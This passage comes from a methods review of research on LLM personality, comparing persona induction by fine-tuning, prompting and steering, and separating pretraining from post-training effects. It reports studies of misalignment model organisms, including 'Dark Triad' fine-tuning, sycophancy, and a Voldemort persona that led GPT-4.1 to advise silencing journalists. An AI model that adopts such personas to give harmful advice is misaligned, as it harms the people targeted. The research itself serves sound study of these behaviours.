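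Fine-tuning can change how a model behaves even when it is meant to leave personality alone, for example by making the model quicker to apologise for mistakes it hasn't made. A researcher who induces a persona by fine-tuning should therefore also train a control version of each model, using the same recipe without the target trait, and measure the persona's effect against that control.

### Whether models keep their order

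Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report the fullest experiment of this kind in *More Than Just Style*. They trained two versions of each of four small chat models, using one contrast from the Myers-Briggs personality test, between Thinking (deciding by logic and consistency) and Feeling (deciding by empathy and personal values). The training data contained 12,159 pairs of answers, one in each style. They trained one version to prefer the Thinking answers and the other to prefer the Feeling answers, so both learned from the same text. On three benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, 22 of 24 changes in accuracy were below 1.2 percentage points, so general damage to the models is an unlikely explanation for the study's other results.

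They then tested the unmodified models, the unmodified models with a prompt, the trained versions, and the trained versions with a prompt that either matched or opposed their training. Three of the models completed a 46-item questionnaire in every condition. The table gives the percentage of Feeling answers:

| Condition | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 63.0 | 39.1 | 47.8 |
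| Feeling prompt | 93.5 | 87.0 | 95.7 |
| Thinking prompt | 8.7 | 6.5 | 2.2 |
| Feeling training | 82.6 | 54.3 | 56.5 |
| Thinking training | 39.1 | 30.4 | 41.3 |
| Feeling training, Feeling prompt | 93.5 | 93.5 | 95.7 |
| Feeling training, Thinking prompt | 10.9 | 13.0 | 2.2 |
| Thinking training, Feeling prompt | 91.3 | 84.8 | 95.7 |
| Thinking training, Thinking prompt | 6.5 | 2.2 | 4.3 |

The models rank differently in responsiveness depending on whether the persona is induced by training or by prompting. The trained Thinking and Feeling versions differ by 20 answers for Llama, 11 for the smaller Qwen and 7 for the larger Qwen. With the two prompts, the differences are 39, 37 and 43 answers respectively. The larger Qwen is the least responsive to training and the most responsive to prompting, so a study that used only one method would have drawn the wrong general conclusion about it.

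One possible reason is that all the models had the same learning rate and stopping rule, which may have meant weaker training for the larger Qwen. Liu and colleagues also trained each version only once, so the random seed may account for some of the difference.

Feeling training and the Feeling prompt had opposite effects on another task, which used Circa, a dataset of indirect replies to questions. The model decides whether a reply means yes, no, a conditional yes or something unclear. All four models chose "unclear" more often after the training and less often with the prompt. Llama 3.2 3B chose it 23.9% of the time unmodified, 72.4% after training and 5.8% with the prompt. The Thinking prompt also made every model choose "unclear" less often, so the wording that the two prompts share, such as the instruction to "make decisions", may have had an effect. A placebo prompt would have tested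 this.

The outcome measure can also change how methods rank. When Banayeeanzade and colleagues induced extraversion, fine-tuning did well on a questionnaire but poorly on the TRAIT scenarios and on a classifier of writing style. Steering a few middle layers matched or beat the best prompt on the latter two. A study that tested fine-tuned models by questionnaire and prompted models by free text therefore couldn't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the measure.

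### Adopting a name and adopting values

A persona may also affect a model in one respect and not in another. Berczi, Kim and colleagues built Personascope, a set of 30 tests released in 2026, to measure two of these respects separately, each on a scale from 0 to 1. "Adoption depth" is how fully the model identifies as the character, including when it is told to drop the persona. "Value drift" is how far the model's answers move toward harmful or misaligned ones.

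They turned GPT-4.1 into Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, in four ways:

| Method | Adoption depth | Value drift |
|---|---|---|
| 32 examples in the prompt | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| Fine-tuning, with the persona tied to a tag | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| Two-sentence system prompt | 0.99 | 0.64 |

All four versions introduced themselves as Voldemort. When asked how a leader could silence critical journalists, the version with examples in its prompt declined to help, while the one with the system prompt recommended turning the public against the journalists. A researcher who used only the examples could have concluded that GPT-4.1's values resist the persona, even though a different prompt would have shifted them considerably.

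The wording of the system prompt mattered as much as the choice of method. Four versions with an instruction to stay in character produced a value drift of 0.56 to 0.66. A version containing only "You are Lord Voldemort" still produced an adoption depth of 0.85, but a value drift of just 0.18.

Differences between models were more consistent. With the Voldemort system prompt, adoption depth was 0.99 for GPT-4.1 and 0.96 for Llama 3.3 70B but only 0.35 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Putting examples in the prompt also had little effect on Claude. Claude adopted the persona of the scientist Marie Curie only shallowly too, so the cause isn't simply a refusal to play villains. The agreement between system prompts and examples is only weak evidence that the difference comes from the model, because both methods add text to the prompt and could fail for the same reason. Berczi and colleagues suggest that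 Anthropic's character and safety training suppresses such personas, but they didn't test this, and they fine-tuned only GPT-4.1.

The scores for the four GPT-4.1 Voldemorts come from 32 samples per test, but most other scores come from only eight. Using a second judge model changed the four Voldemorts' adoption depth by no more than 0.01. A commenter on the post still doubted that prompting generally instills a persona as deeply as fine-tuning, citing earlier work in which the two differed a good deal under adversarial questioning. The commenter also asked whether large models are just better at following system prompts. If they are, the comparison between methods will depend on model size.

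### When the largest change comes from the lowest baseline

A trait may also seem easy to induce because the model started far from it. Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, fine-tuned seven models from OpenAI, Google and Meta on questionnaires about Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy, with every answer at the extreme that indicates more of the trait. They adjusted items so that half the answers were "strongly agree" and half "strongly disagree", which kept the models from learning simply to agree. Then they gave the models the Short Dark Triad, a questionnaire with none of the training items, scored from 1 to 5. These are the averages over the seven models:

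| Fine-tuned on | Machiavellianism | Narcissism | Psychopathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.73 | 2.65 | 2.16 |
| Machiavellianism items | 4.22 | 3.60 | 3.86 |
| Narcissism items | 3.81 | 3.69 | 3.36 |
| Psychopathy items | 3.96 | 3.44 | 3.58 |
| All three | 3.99 | 3.76 | 3.57 |

Psychopathy rose by the most points in every row. Even the models trained on Machiavellianism items gained 1.70 points on psychopathy and only 1.49 on Machiavellianism. But psychopathy also started lowest, as Lulla and colleagues point out, and it never became the highest score. As a share of the possible increase, Machiavellianism rose the most in every row. The models trained on Machiavellianism items made 66% of the possible increase on that trait and 60% on psychopathy.

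Developers have presumably trained these models away from psychopathic answers, but in raw points that tendency looks like susceptibility to the persona rather than resistance. A comparison of two models with different baselines can mislead in the same way.

The averages don't show how the seven models compare. The standard deviation of the Machiavellianism score rose from 0.29 before training on that trait to 0.75 afterward, so some models or runs changed much more than others. The GPT models also trained on fewer psychopathy items than the other models, because OpenAI's usage rules blocked 20 of the 64.

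### A stable persona can be the wrong one

Fine-tuning can also make a persona look more firmly established than it is. Rajput, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Drift in LLM Personality Induction*, fine-tuned five models on personal essays whose writers had known Big Five profiles. They classed each trait as high or low, giving 32 possible profiles, and asked the models to answer a questionnaire as each one. The questionnaire came in three formats, with numbered, worded or lettered answers.

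Fine-tuning reduced the variance of the answers by about 15% to 33%, and the format made little difference afterwards. But no fine-tuned version of the standard models reproduced more than 2 of the 32 full profiles, compared with 1 expected by chance. Gemma 7B did best among the standard models, reproducing 3 before any fine-tuning.

A model that gets each trait right 62% of the time, independently of the others, will match all five traits in only about 3 of the 32 profiles. So these results are compatible with modest success on single traits, which Rajput and colleagues also observed. But they don't support treating lower variance as evidence that the models adopted the persona. Because the variance covers all 32 profiles, some of the drop could mean that the models distinguished the profiles less well.

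The two tests therefore need to measure accuracy as well as stability. A model that gives the same middling answers under every method will keep its rank, and its tendency will persist under any opposing prompt, because it isn't expressing any of the personas.

### What survives an opposing persona

On the Thinking–Feeling questionnaire, training had almost no effect once the model was prompted to take the opposite trait. When Liu and colleagues gave a Feeling-trained model the Thinking prompt, or the reverse, its score was within three answers of what the same prompt produced in the unmodified model. For the larger Qwen, the two scores were the same.

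The other tasks, which included interpreting text, choosing between gambles and bargaining, gave a different result. In one, the model chose between two machines with unknown payouts. The unmodified Llama 3.2 3B picked the less-tested machine 74.3% of the time, and the Feeling-trained version 31.3%. With the Thinking prompt, these figures were 78.6% and 66.3%. The prompt therefore reduced the effect of training from 43.0 points to 12.3, about 29% of its original size.

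Liu and colleagues made 138 such comparisons, each for one model, one task and one direction of training. They classed the tendency as retained in 73.9% of them and concluded that it often persists under opposing instructions. That may well be right, but the percentage is a poor measure of how often the tendency persists, for two reasons.

In 24 of the comparisons, training alone had changed nothing, so there was no tendency to retain, yet the scoring rule counts them as retained. Leaving them out lowers the figure to 68%.

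The rule also compares the trained, prompted model with the unmodified model without a prompt, which mixes the effect of training with the effect of the prompt. In a bargaining task without a prompt, the unmodified Qwen2.5 3B walked away from 85.2% of negotiations and the Feeling-trained version from 99.7%. With the opposing Thinking prompt, the unmodified model walked away from 4.3% and the trained one from 84.1%. Training raised the rate under that prompt by about 80 points, but the result counts as a reversal because 84.1% is slightly below 85.2%.

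The opposite mistake also occurs, where a comparison counts as retained even though the training effect has disappeared. For example, Thinking training lowered Llama 3.2 3B's choice of the riskier gamble from 54.5% to 50.7%, but with the Feeling prompt, the trained and unmodified models both chose it 23.0% of the time.

$R$ avoids both mistakes by comparing the trained and unmodified models under the same prompt. The training effect kept its direction in 41 of the 42 comparisons that involve interpreting text, whereas the published rule gives 33. In most of those 41, the effect was at least as large as it was without a prompt.

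The prompts overrode training on the questionnaire but not on these tasks. Training may have changed habits of judgement that an instruction about personality doesn't reach. But in some of these tasks, the "opposing" prompt didn't push against the trained tendency. When Llama 3.2 3B classified film reviews, the Feeling prompt left its share of positive labels almost unchanged, at 39.8% compared with 39.6%. On Circa, the Feeling prompt pushed the models in the same direction as Thinking training. A tendency's survival is informative only if the prompt moves the unmodified model against that tendency, so a researcher should check this on every task before calculating $R$.

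The size of the effect is also uncertain because several of the tasks are variants of one another, so the 138 comparisons aren't independent. In addition, the study has no estimate of how much the results would change with another training seed.

It also tested tendencies that the researchers had just put there. To test the tendencies that released models already have, a researcher can give two models the same opposing persona and see how much of the gap between them remains:

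$$R_{AB} = \frac{s_{A,P} - s_{B,P}}{s_{A,0} - s_{B,0}}$$

In the invented example, model A has a baseline agreeableness of 3.0 and model B of 4.2. If a disagreeable persona lowers them to 1.5 and 2.1, half of the 1.2-point gap remains. Using several opposing prompts of increasing strength makes the result more convincing, since a gap that persists under all of them is unlikely to be due to one weak prompt. Repeating the measurement later in the conversation helps detect a fading persona, which would make the original tendency seem to have survived.

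In Liu and colleagues' experiment, a remaining difference must come from the added training, because the trained and unmodified models are otherwise the same. Two released models differ in pretraining, post-training and often architecture, and $R_{AB}$ can't be used to separate the effects of these factors.

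## Separating pretraining from post-training

If a gap between two models persists under every persona, it must come from the models themselves, but pretraining, post-training or both could have caused it. With open models, researchers can separate the two by measuring the same model before and after post-training, or by giving two pretrained models the same post-training data.

### Measuring the same model twice

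A checkpoint is a copy of a model's parameters saved during training. Developers of open models often publish one from the end of pretraining (the base model) and one from the end of post-training. Both have the same architecture, pretraining data and pretraining seed. In the matched-checkpoint design, a researcher gives both the same prompts, and any difference in their answers beyond noise comes from post-training.

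With a matched pair for each of two models, A and B, the gap between the finished models splits into two parts:

$$A_{\text{post}} - B_{\text{post}} = (A_{\text{base}} - B_{\text{base}}) + \left[(A_{\text{post}} - A_{\text{base}}) - (B_{\text{post}} - B_{\text{base}})\right]$$

If two base models score 3.1 and 3.0 on agreeableness and their finished versions score 3.9 and 4.5, the final gap of −0.6 is the sum of a 0.1 gap after pretraining and a −0.7 change during post-training. Responsiveness can be compared the same way, using the change that a persona produces in each score instead of the score itself.

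The split shows when the gap appeared, but not necessarily what caused it. The effect of post-training depends on the pretrained model, so identical post-training could have raised model A's score by 0.8 points and model B's by 1.5.

The base model may also have had some assistant-like training. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) measured how readily 30 open models, across 741 checkpoints, abandoned a verdict when the user disagreed. In OLMo-3 7B, a fully open model from the Allen Institute for AI, this measure rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 training steps, when the developers began mixing instruction data into the later part of pretraining. Researchers who start their comparison from the finished base model would attribute that rise to pretraining. In the Swiss model Apertus 8B, the measure stayed low until supervised fine-tuning.

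The names of the later stages can mislead too. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) points out that supervised fine-tuning for OLMo-3's Instruct version starts from the fine-tuned Think version, which was trained to reason at length. The step from "base" to "Instruct fine-tuning" therefore also includes reasoning training.

### Keeping the interface from becoming the difference

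Base models continue documents, while chat models are designed for conversations with special markers for each turn. The base version of Qwen3 1.7B produced gibberish when *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) gave it chat-formatted prompts, so the study used plain text for the base model and kept the chat format for the post-trained one. The word "philosophy" appeared in 34% of the post-trained model's answers to introspective questions and under 9% of the base model's. The paper acknowledges that this comparison mixes the effects of post-training and prompt format.

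The remedy is a prompt format that works for both models. Zhou and colleagues write each question as plain text with a persona, a situation and two options, ending in "Answer:". Four worked examples come first to show the base model the task, and their answers are B, A, B and A to avoid biasing it towards one letter. The researchers then compare the probabilities of A and B as the next word. Huang and Cai label the turns with plain "User" and "Assistant" lines, and flag any checkpoint that fails a comprehension test with known answers.

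Plain text puts the chat model outside its usual setting, so it is worth also measuring that model in its chat format. Comparing the chat model with the base model in plain text isolates the effect of the changed parameters, and comparing the chat model's results in the two formats gives the effect of the chat format. When Zhou and colleagues ran this check, their main result hardly changed for OLMo-3 but was no longer statistically significant for Qwen2.5.

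It also helps to record how much probability the model gives to the permitted answers. In one check, the post-trained version of Qwen2.5 gave A and B a combined probability of as little as 0.2%. Comparing A with B then means comparing two answers the model would almost never give.

Models that reason before answering need one more control, because their written reasoning may change the answer. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* inserts an empty reasoning block so that the model answers immediately. The model's weights stay the same, so any change in the answers comes from leaving out the reasoning.

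*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) measures how closely models' choices match people's. In almost every direct comparison, base models matched people's choices more closely than their own post-trained versions did. The result was similar across several prompt formats, so the format is unlikely to explain it.

### How post-training changes the effect of a persona

Zhou and colleagues applied the matched-checkpoint design to responsiveness. They used seven pairs of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and 57 persona attributes, including age, gender, risk tolerance, empathy and meal habits. A persona effect is the change in log odds when one attribute changes. Here $x$ is that effect in the base model and $y$ is the effect in the post-trained model.

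The simplest possibility is that post-training turns every persona effect up or down by the same factor, $\hat y = g x$. They call this shared scaling. The alternative is a separate factor, or gain, for each combination of attribute and task:

$$\hat y = g_{ab}\, x$$

Here $a$ is the attribute and $b$ is one of three tasks (giving an opinion, making a decision or judging someone's behaviour), which makes 171 gains. More gains will always fit the original data better, so the researchers estimated them on 181 questions and tested the predictions on 45 new ones. They scored the predictions with

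$$Q^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (y - \hat y)^2}{\sum y^2}$$

where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than predicting that personas have no effect. (The actual sums also weight attributes and questions so that no category dominates.) One "point" is 0.01 of $Q^2$.

Temperature distorts raw comparisons of log odds, but it doesn't affect this test because the fitted gains adjust to it. If separate gains predict better than one shared gain, post-training must have changed some persona effects more than others.

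In OLMo-3, separate gains improved the prediction by 3.1 points. Supervised fine-tuning strengthened 157 of the 171 combinations of attribute and task, but weakened the effect of gender in all three tasks. A researcher who tested only male and female personas would have concluded that fine-tuning made OLMo-3 less responsive, even though it made the model more responsive to almost every other attribute.

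The improvement is real but modest. It removes about 8% of the squared error that shared scaling leaves. The results for all seven pairs were:

| Model | $Q^2$ from the model's own base effects, one shared gain | Points added by separate gains | $Q^2$ from another model's post-trained effects (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.47 |
| OLMo-2 | 0.79 | −0.02 | 0.46 |
| OLMo-3 | 0.62 | 3.10 | 0.41 |
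| Qwen2.5 | 0.77 | 1.28 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3 | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.78 | 1.13 | 0.48 |
| Tülu 3 | 0.72 | 2.11 | 0.49 |

Only OLMo-3 and Qwen2.5 passed the strictest statistical test, and only OLMo-3 passed every robustness check.

The first and last columns bear most directly on where responsiveness comes from. A base model's persona effects, multiplied by a single number, predict most of what its post-trained version does. Some of this only reflects what all models have in common, since a cautious persona will push almost any model toward the safer option. The last column gives a rough idea of how much, using another model's post-trained effects, rescaled to fit. These predict worse than the base model's own effects in 40 of 42 comparisons. One of the two exceptions involves Tülu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct, which are different post-trainings of the same base model. Tülu's effects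 predicted Llama's with a $Q^2$ of 0.70, better than the base model's effects did. So a good deal of how a model responds to personas seems to come from its pretraining.

The stages of post-training also differ. For three models, Zhou and colleagues could separate supervised fine-tuning from direct preference optimization (DPO), a common form of preference training. Compared with assuming no change, shared scaling left 63% to 97% of the error for supervised fine-tuning but only 22% to 31% for DPO. In OLMo-3 the two stages changed the persona effects by similar amounts overall, so the difference isn't just that DPO does less. Supervised fine-tuning rearranged which attributes matter, while DPO mostly made the existing effects larger. The final reinforcement learning stage changed little.

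These results concern forced choices between two answers. A multiplier also can't represent an effect that was absent before post-training. The personas were single sentences, and when the researchers inserted a trait sentence into a full profile of a person, the sentence's effect in the base models shrank to 2–10% of its original size.

### Predictable without being portable

Zhou and colleagues tested whether post-training affects every model in much the same way, in which case researchers could learn the 171 gains once and reuse them. They took the gains from one pair, adjusted their overall size to fit a second pair, and used them to predict the second pair's effects on new questions. Seven pairs give 42 such transfers. The borrowed gains predicted worse than shared scaling in 40 of them, and the difference was significant in 29.

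The clearest case is OLMo-3, whose own gains improved the prediction by 3.1 points, while gains borrowed from the other models worsened it by 1.8 points on average. A more flexible method, which also let the researchers shrink the borrowed differences between attributes, removed the significant losses but brought no significant benefit. Random error in the borrowed gains is probably not the main reason for the shortfall. Under the researchers' model of that error, it explained at most 17% in any of the 29 significant cases.

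They sum this up by saying that persona effects can be "predictable without being portable". A pattern may hold when the same model is asked new questions, yet fail to hold in another model. For example, if fine-tuning strengthened the effect of empathy more than that of age in OLMo-3, researchers would still have to test Llama to find out whether the same is true there.

Similar-looking gains also don't guarantee that one model's gains will predict another's effects better than shared scaling does. Suppose two attributes both have a base effect of 1, with gains of 1.1 and 0.9 in the source model and 0.9 and 1.1 in the target model. The (uncentred) correlation between the two sets of gains is 0.98, because all the gains are close to 1. But shared scaling predicts 1 for both attributes, with a mean squared error of 0.01, while the borrowed gains, after the best overall rescaling, predict about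 1.08 and 0.88, with an error of about 0.04. The borrowed gains put the attributes in the wrong order, which would have been clear if the average gain had been subtracted before calculating the correlation.

Even within a single finished model, rewording the prompt can have this effect. In all six models the researchers tested, measuring the attributes again predicted the new persona effects better than reusing the old effects. For Qwen3, the old effects had a $Q^2$ of only 0.28 after rewording, but multiplying them all by one number raised it to 0.81, so the rewording mostly changed their overall strength. For OLMo-3, a single multiplier made no difference, while new gains raised $Q^2$ from 0.70 to 0.75.

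### Swapping the instruction data

Cross-tuning can show whether a post-training dataset would have had the same effect on a different base model, which matched checkpoints can't. The researcher fine-tunes each of two pretrained models on each of two instruction datasets. If a behaviour comes from the dataset, models fine-tuned on the same dataset should behave alike, and if it comes from the pretrained model, the dataset should matter less.

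*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) used this design to study 32 cognitive biases, such as anchoring and loss aversion. Each bias score compares a model's answers to two versions of a question. To measure anchoring, one version asks how much of a budget the model would allocate, and the other first asks whether it intends to allocate more than 74%. Scores run from −1 to 1, and a positive score means the model's bias is in the same direction as people's typically is.

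The researchers used two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and Google's T5-11B, and two datasets. Tulu-2 consists largely of conversations, while Flan is a collection of over a thousand language tasks, which they cut to about the size of Tulu-2. They trained each model on each dataset with three seeds, which gave 12 models. To save computing power, they adjusted only a set of added parameters.

To see which models resembled each other, they treated each model's 32 scores as a point in space and calculated silhouette scores. For a model whose average distance is $d_{\text{in}}$ to the others in its group and $d_{\text{out}}$ to those in the other group, the silhouette is

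$$s = \frac{d_{\text{out}} - d_{\text{in}}}{\max(d_{\text{in}}, d_{\text{out}})}$$

The score is near 1 when groups are tight and well separated, and near 0 when they are poorly separated. It averaged 0.104 for grouping by pretrained model, 0.028 for grouping by instruction data, and 0.014 for random groups. Itzhak and colleagues concluded that these biases come mainly from pretraining and that instruction data adjusts them only slightly.

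The ranking seems right, but "minor" is too strong. A silhouette of 0.104 is low in absolute terms. When the researchers used the scores for individual scenarios rather than averages for each bias, the grouping by instruction data was also statistically significant, at 0.034 compared with 0.066 for pretrained model. Some individual biases clearly follow the data. These are averages over three seeds for two of the 32, picked because they contrast so clearly:

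| | OLMo, Tulu-2 | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tulu-2 | T5, Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief bias (valid arguments) | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Loss aversion | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 |

Here, belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, depends on the pretrained model, while loss aversion depends on the instruction data.

The published averages allow the same split for all 32 biases together. Of the variation among the four combinations, 45% is associated with the pretrained model, 30% with the instruction data and the rest with the interaction between them. Seed noise inflates all three components. After subtracting an estimate of this noise, based on the spread across seeds, the shares are about 55% for the pretrained model and 27% for the instruction data. Pretraining matters about twice as much as the instruction data in this experiment,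 but it is far from the only factor.

The random seed alone sometimes made a large difference. The three OLMo models trained on Tulu-2 scored −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27 on status-quo bias. In a cross-tuning experiment with one seed per combination, researchers could easily have attributed that spread to the data or the pretrained model.

Belief bias also shows how matched checkpoints and cross-tuning can appear to disagree. The base models scored close to zero (0.04 for OLMo and −0.03 for T5), while their developers' fine-tuned versions scored −0.32 and 0.50. Comparing matched checkpoints would therefore correctly show that the bias appeared in post-training. Cross-tuning shows that the direction of the bias depended on the pretrained model, whichever dataset the researchers used. Itzhak and colleagues describe this as a latent bias that fine-tuning brings out.

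They repeated the analysis on six models that other teams had fine-tuned from Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, using either Tulu-2 or the conversation collection ShareGPT. The silhouette scores, based on individual scenarios, were 0.096 when the models were grouped by pretrained model and 0.014 when they were grouped by instruction data. This is useful support because different teams had fully fine-tuned these models. But there are only ten ways to divide six models into two groups of three, so even a perfect grouping would occur by chance one time in ten.

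Two larger limits matter for research on personality. First, cognitive biases aren't personality traits. Developers probably put more effort into making assistants kind than into reducing anchoring, so personality may depend more on post-training than these biases do. Second, the effect of the pretrained model still combines several causes. OLMo and T5 differ in pretraining data, architecture and size, so the 0.104 can't be attributed to data alone.

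### Two post-trainings of one base model

Cross-tuning with supervised fine-tuning alone may also understate what full post-training can do. Huang and Cai compared finished models with the same base but different post-training. In a typical trial, a narrator describes an action, such as putting peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. The researchers write the assistant's first verdict ("wrong" or "acceptable") so that every checkpoint starts from the same answer. The user then disagrees or makes a neutral remark, and the researchers measure how much more often the model changes its verdict after the disagreement.

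The researchers separated the average amount of yielding from the pattern of which items a model yields on. The average was usually well above zero before post-training, which then moved it up or down by a median of 0.11. The base model, however, had little of the finished model's pattern. The researchers predicted each finished model's pattern from an earlier or related checkpoint, after accounting for how that checkpoint answered without pressure. On a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 means the checkpoint's own pattern adds nothing, a model's own DPO checkpoint scored 0.85 to 0.98, the base model at most 0.15, and another post-training of the same base at most 0.44.

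On the peanut item, disagreement raised the chance of a changed verdict from 0.12 to 0.94 in Hermes 3, a community post-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B. In Meta's own post-trained version of the same base model, the chance rose from 0.49 to 0.60.

Psychologists would associate yielding to a user with agreeableness. If agreeableness varies by situation, two assistants from one base model could have the same average score but be agreeable in different situations. Comparing averages would miss this, so it is worth comparing models item by item as well.

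The result depends on the kind of post-training. Five versions of OLMo-3 skipped supervised fine-tuning and went straight to reinforcement learning. For these, the base model predicted far more of the final pattern, with scores of 0.33 to 0.94 on a version of the measure that covers every kind of pressure in the study.

### A direction is not a level

Evidence from inside the network seems to favour pretraining even more strongly. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* looks for four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) at 17 points in OLMo-3 7B's pretraining. The researchers described a character called Alex to the base model and asked what Alex would do, for example on finding a neighbour's wallet. They used the answers to compute a steering direction for each trait in the usual way, then had a judge model rate how much steering with it increased the trait.

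Usable directions existed after 0.22% of pretraining. The traits developed at different speeds, with evil reaching its full effect by about 12 billion tokens and humour barely emerging by the end. The early directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to the final ones (1 would mean identical), but they could still steer the finished chat model. The main results held for Apertus 8B, although its first public checkpoint comes 1.4% of the way through pretraining and its early directions for evil hardly affected the finished assistant.

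The paper concludes that "Pretraining sets the persona; post-training only tunes its volume". Its experiments support a narrower claim, because a model can have a direction for a trait without showing much of the trait. Let $\bar h_+$ and $\bar h_-$ be the average internal states with and without the trait. If post-training moves every internal state by the same amount $\delta$, the direction doesn't change:

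$$(\bar h_+ + \delta) - (\bar h_- + \delta) = \bar h_+ - \bar h_-$$

The model's default position along that direction can still shift a lot. A base model and its chat version may therefore have the same direction for rudeness, even though one is often rude and the other almost never is.

The same distinction affects how to read the paper's finding that most of the suppression happens during preference training (DPO). The researchers report how much a trait increases when they steer the model toward it. For evil and sycophancy, this increase shrank mainly during DPO. For impoliteness, it had already shrunk during supervised fine-tuning, perhaps because the example answers were so polite. A smaller increase means that the model responds less to steering. It doesn't by itself show that the trait's default level fell, since the size of the increase also depends on where the model started.

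A full comparison therefore needs the trait score at each checkpoint under three conditions: with no persona, with a prompt to express the trait, and with steering.

### How much pretraining decides

Post-training changes default trait scores. *The Personality Illusion* found shifts in openness, agreeableness and neuroticism. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) compares four matched pairs of models from the Qwen and Gemma families on agreeableness and two values, benevolence and universalism. Scores rose in 11 of the 12 comparisons, and the average increase across all 12 was 0.88 points. Because the models in each pair share the same pretraining, differences in pretraining data or architecture can't explain these increases.

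It is less clear whether the higher scores reflect a change in disposition. Base models often answer questionnaires erratically, which tends to put their scores near the middle of the scale, so part of the rise may come from post-trained models answering more consistently. The study also compared questionnaire profiles with profiles drawn from the models' behaviour. After post-training, the models described themselves as kinder, but their descriptions of their own traits matched their behaviour less closely. The average correlation for traits fell from 0.525 to 0.275.

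A controlled experiment gives stronger evidence that post-training can set a default. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used survey questions that most Democrats and most Republicans answer differently. They fine-tuned the Llama 3.1 8B base model separately on 11 mixtures of the two parties' answers, from entirely Republican to entirely Democratic. Among the resulting models' partisan answers, the share that matched the Democratic majority ranged from 0% to 99%. All the models had the same pretraining, so pretraining can't explain the differences between them.

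The models were trained directly on the opinions that the test measured, though in different words. Their answers shifted less on questions that the training data didn't cover. The experiment shows how far post-training *can* move a model. Ordinary post-training rarely targets a trait so directly and may move a model much less.

The order of training stages mattered too. After one round of fine-tuning had given a model a strong preference, a second round on evenly mixed data removed it, but DPO on the same mixture changed the model little. Two assistants with the same last training stage may therefore still differ because of an earlier stage of post-training, and it would be a mistake to attribute that difference to pretraining.

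The evidence fits together better if "disposition" can mean more than one thing. Pretraining supplies the characters and traits that a model can express, and much of the pattern in how it responds to personas. Post-training has more control over a trait's default level and the situations in which it shows. Consistent with this, *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) finds that the network components that carry a user's stated opinion into the answer in Llama 3.1 8B already exist in the base model. In the instruction-tuned version, the ten strongest of these in the early layers have more than twice the effect.

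The opening comparison, in which Mistral 7B Instruct responded less to an agreeable persona than Llama 2-Chat 7B did, would be a good case for cross-tuning. The six community models that Itzhak and colleagues tested are built on the same two base models, with versions of each base tuned on each of the two instruction datasets. A researcher could give all six the agreeable and disagreeable personas. If the Mistral versions responded less regardless of the dataset, the cause would probably lie in the pretrained model. If the gap disappeared when the datasets matched, the companies' own post-training would be the more likely cause.

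## Separating training data from architecture

Cross-tuning can trace a difference between two models back to pretraining, but it can't show whether their training text, architecture or size caused it. To separate these causes, researchers have to train models that differ in only one of them.

### A family tree of six chat models

A cheaper approach is to look for patterns among existing models. Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou (2025), in *Decoding Emergent Big Five Traits in Large Language Models*, gave the 60-item BFI-2 to six chat models: Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Gemma 9B, Qwen 7B, MythoMax 13B and StripedHyena 7B. Each model answered at 21 temperatures between 0 and 2. The models differed significantly on every Big Five trait except neuroticism. The researchers then ran a clustering algorithm that joins the models with the most similar trait profiles first and continues until all six form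 a single tree.

They read the tree as a sign that architecture shapes personality. Qwen and StripedHyena ended up at opposite ends of it, which they connect to the models' different attention mechanisms. They suggest that such differences outweigh whatever training data the models share, but they say the analysis isn't causal and call for more controlled experiments.

The tree gives little support even to the weaker claim. The paper describes Llama and Mistral as using the same type of attention, yet they are in different parts of the tree. Mistral is grouped with Gemma, which uses a different type, and Llama is next to StripedHyena, the only one of the six that isn't a standard transformer.

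The order of the models along the edge of such a tree is also partly arbitrary. Flipping any of the five joins leaves the tree unchanged, so the same six models can appear in 32 different orders. The height at which two branches meet shows how dissimilar they are. Qwen and StripedHyena meet only at the last join, but so does every other pair of models on opposite sides of it.

### Why released models can't separate the causes

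Leaving interactions aside, the difference between two released models' trait scores is a sum:

$$s_A - s_B = \Delta_{\text{architecture}} + \Delta_{\text{data}} + \Delta_{\text{size}} + \Delta_{\text{tokenizer}} + \Delta_{\text{post-training}} + \Delta_{\text{seed}}$$

(The tokenizer splits text into the units a model reads.) The researcher observes only the total. Six models provide five independent differences for each trait, and each difference has six unknown parts. A clustering algorithm can't separate these parts because it also works on the totals. It will also produce clusters from any set of profiles, including random ones.

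Comparing more models would help if they came in the right combinations, such as two architectures trained on the same text. But a developer usually chooses the text, tokenizer, size and post-training together, so grouping models by attention mechanism often amounts to grouping them by company. Most companies don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't tell how much of it two models share.

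*Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) has the same problem when it compares models' internal states. It uses probes, simple classifiers trained on those states, to detect when a reasoning model is about to agree with the user. On a Falcon model that combines transformer and state-space components, the probes did worse than a classifier that read only the text. The paper takes this as strong evidence that Falcon keeps the information in its state-space components, which the probes didn't read. However, Falcon's developers also trained it with reinforcement learning, while the other models learned from a stronger model's outputs. The paper also suggests that the training method affects where these signals end up, so either difference could explain the result. Probing the state-space components directly would test the architectural explanation.

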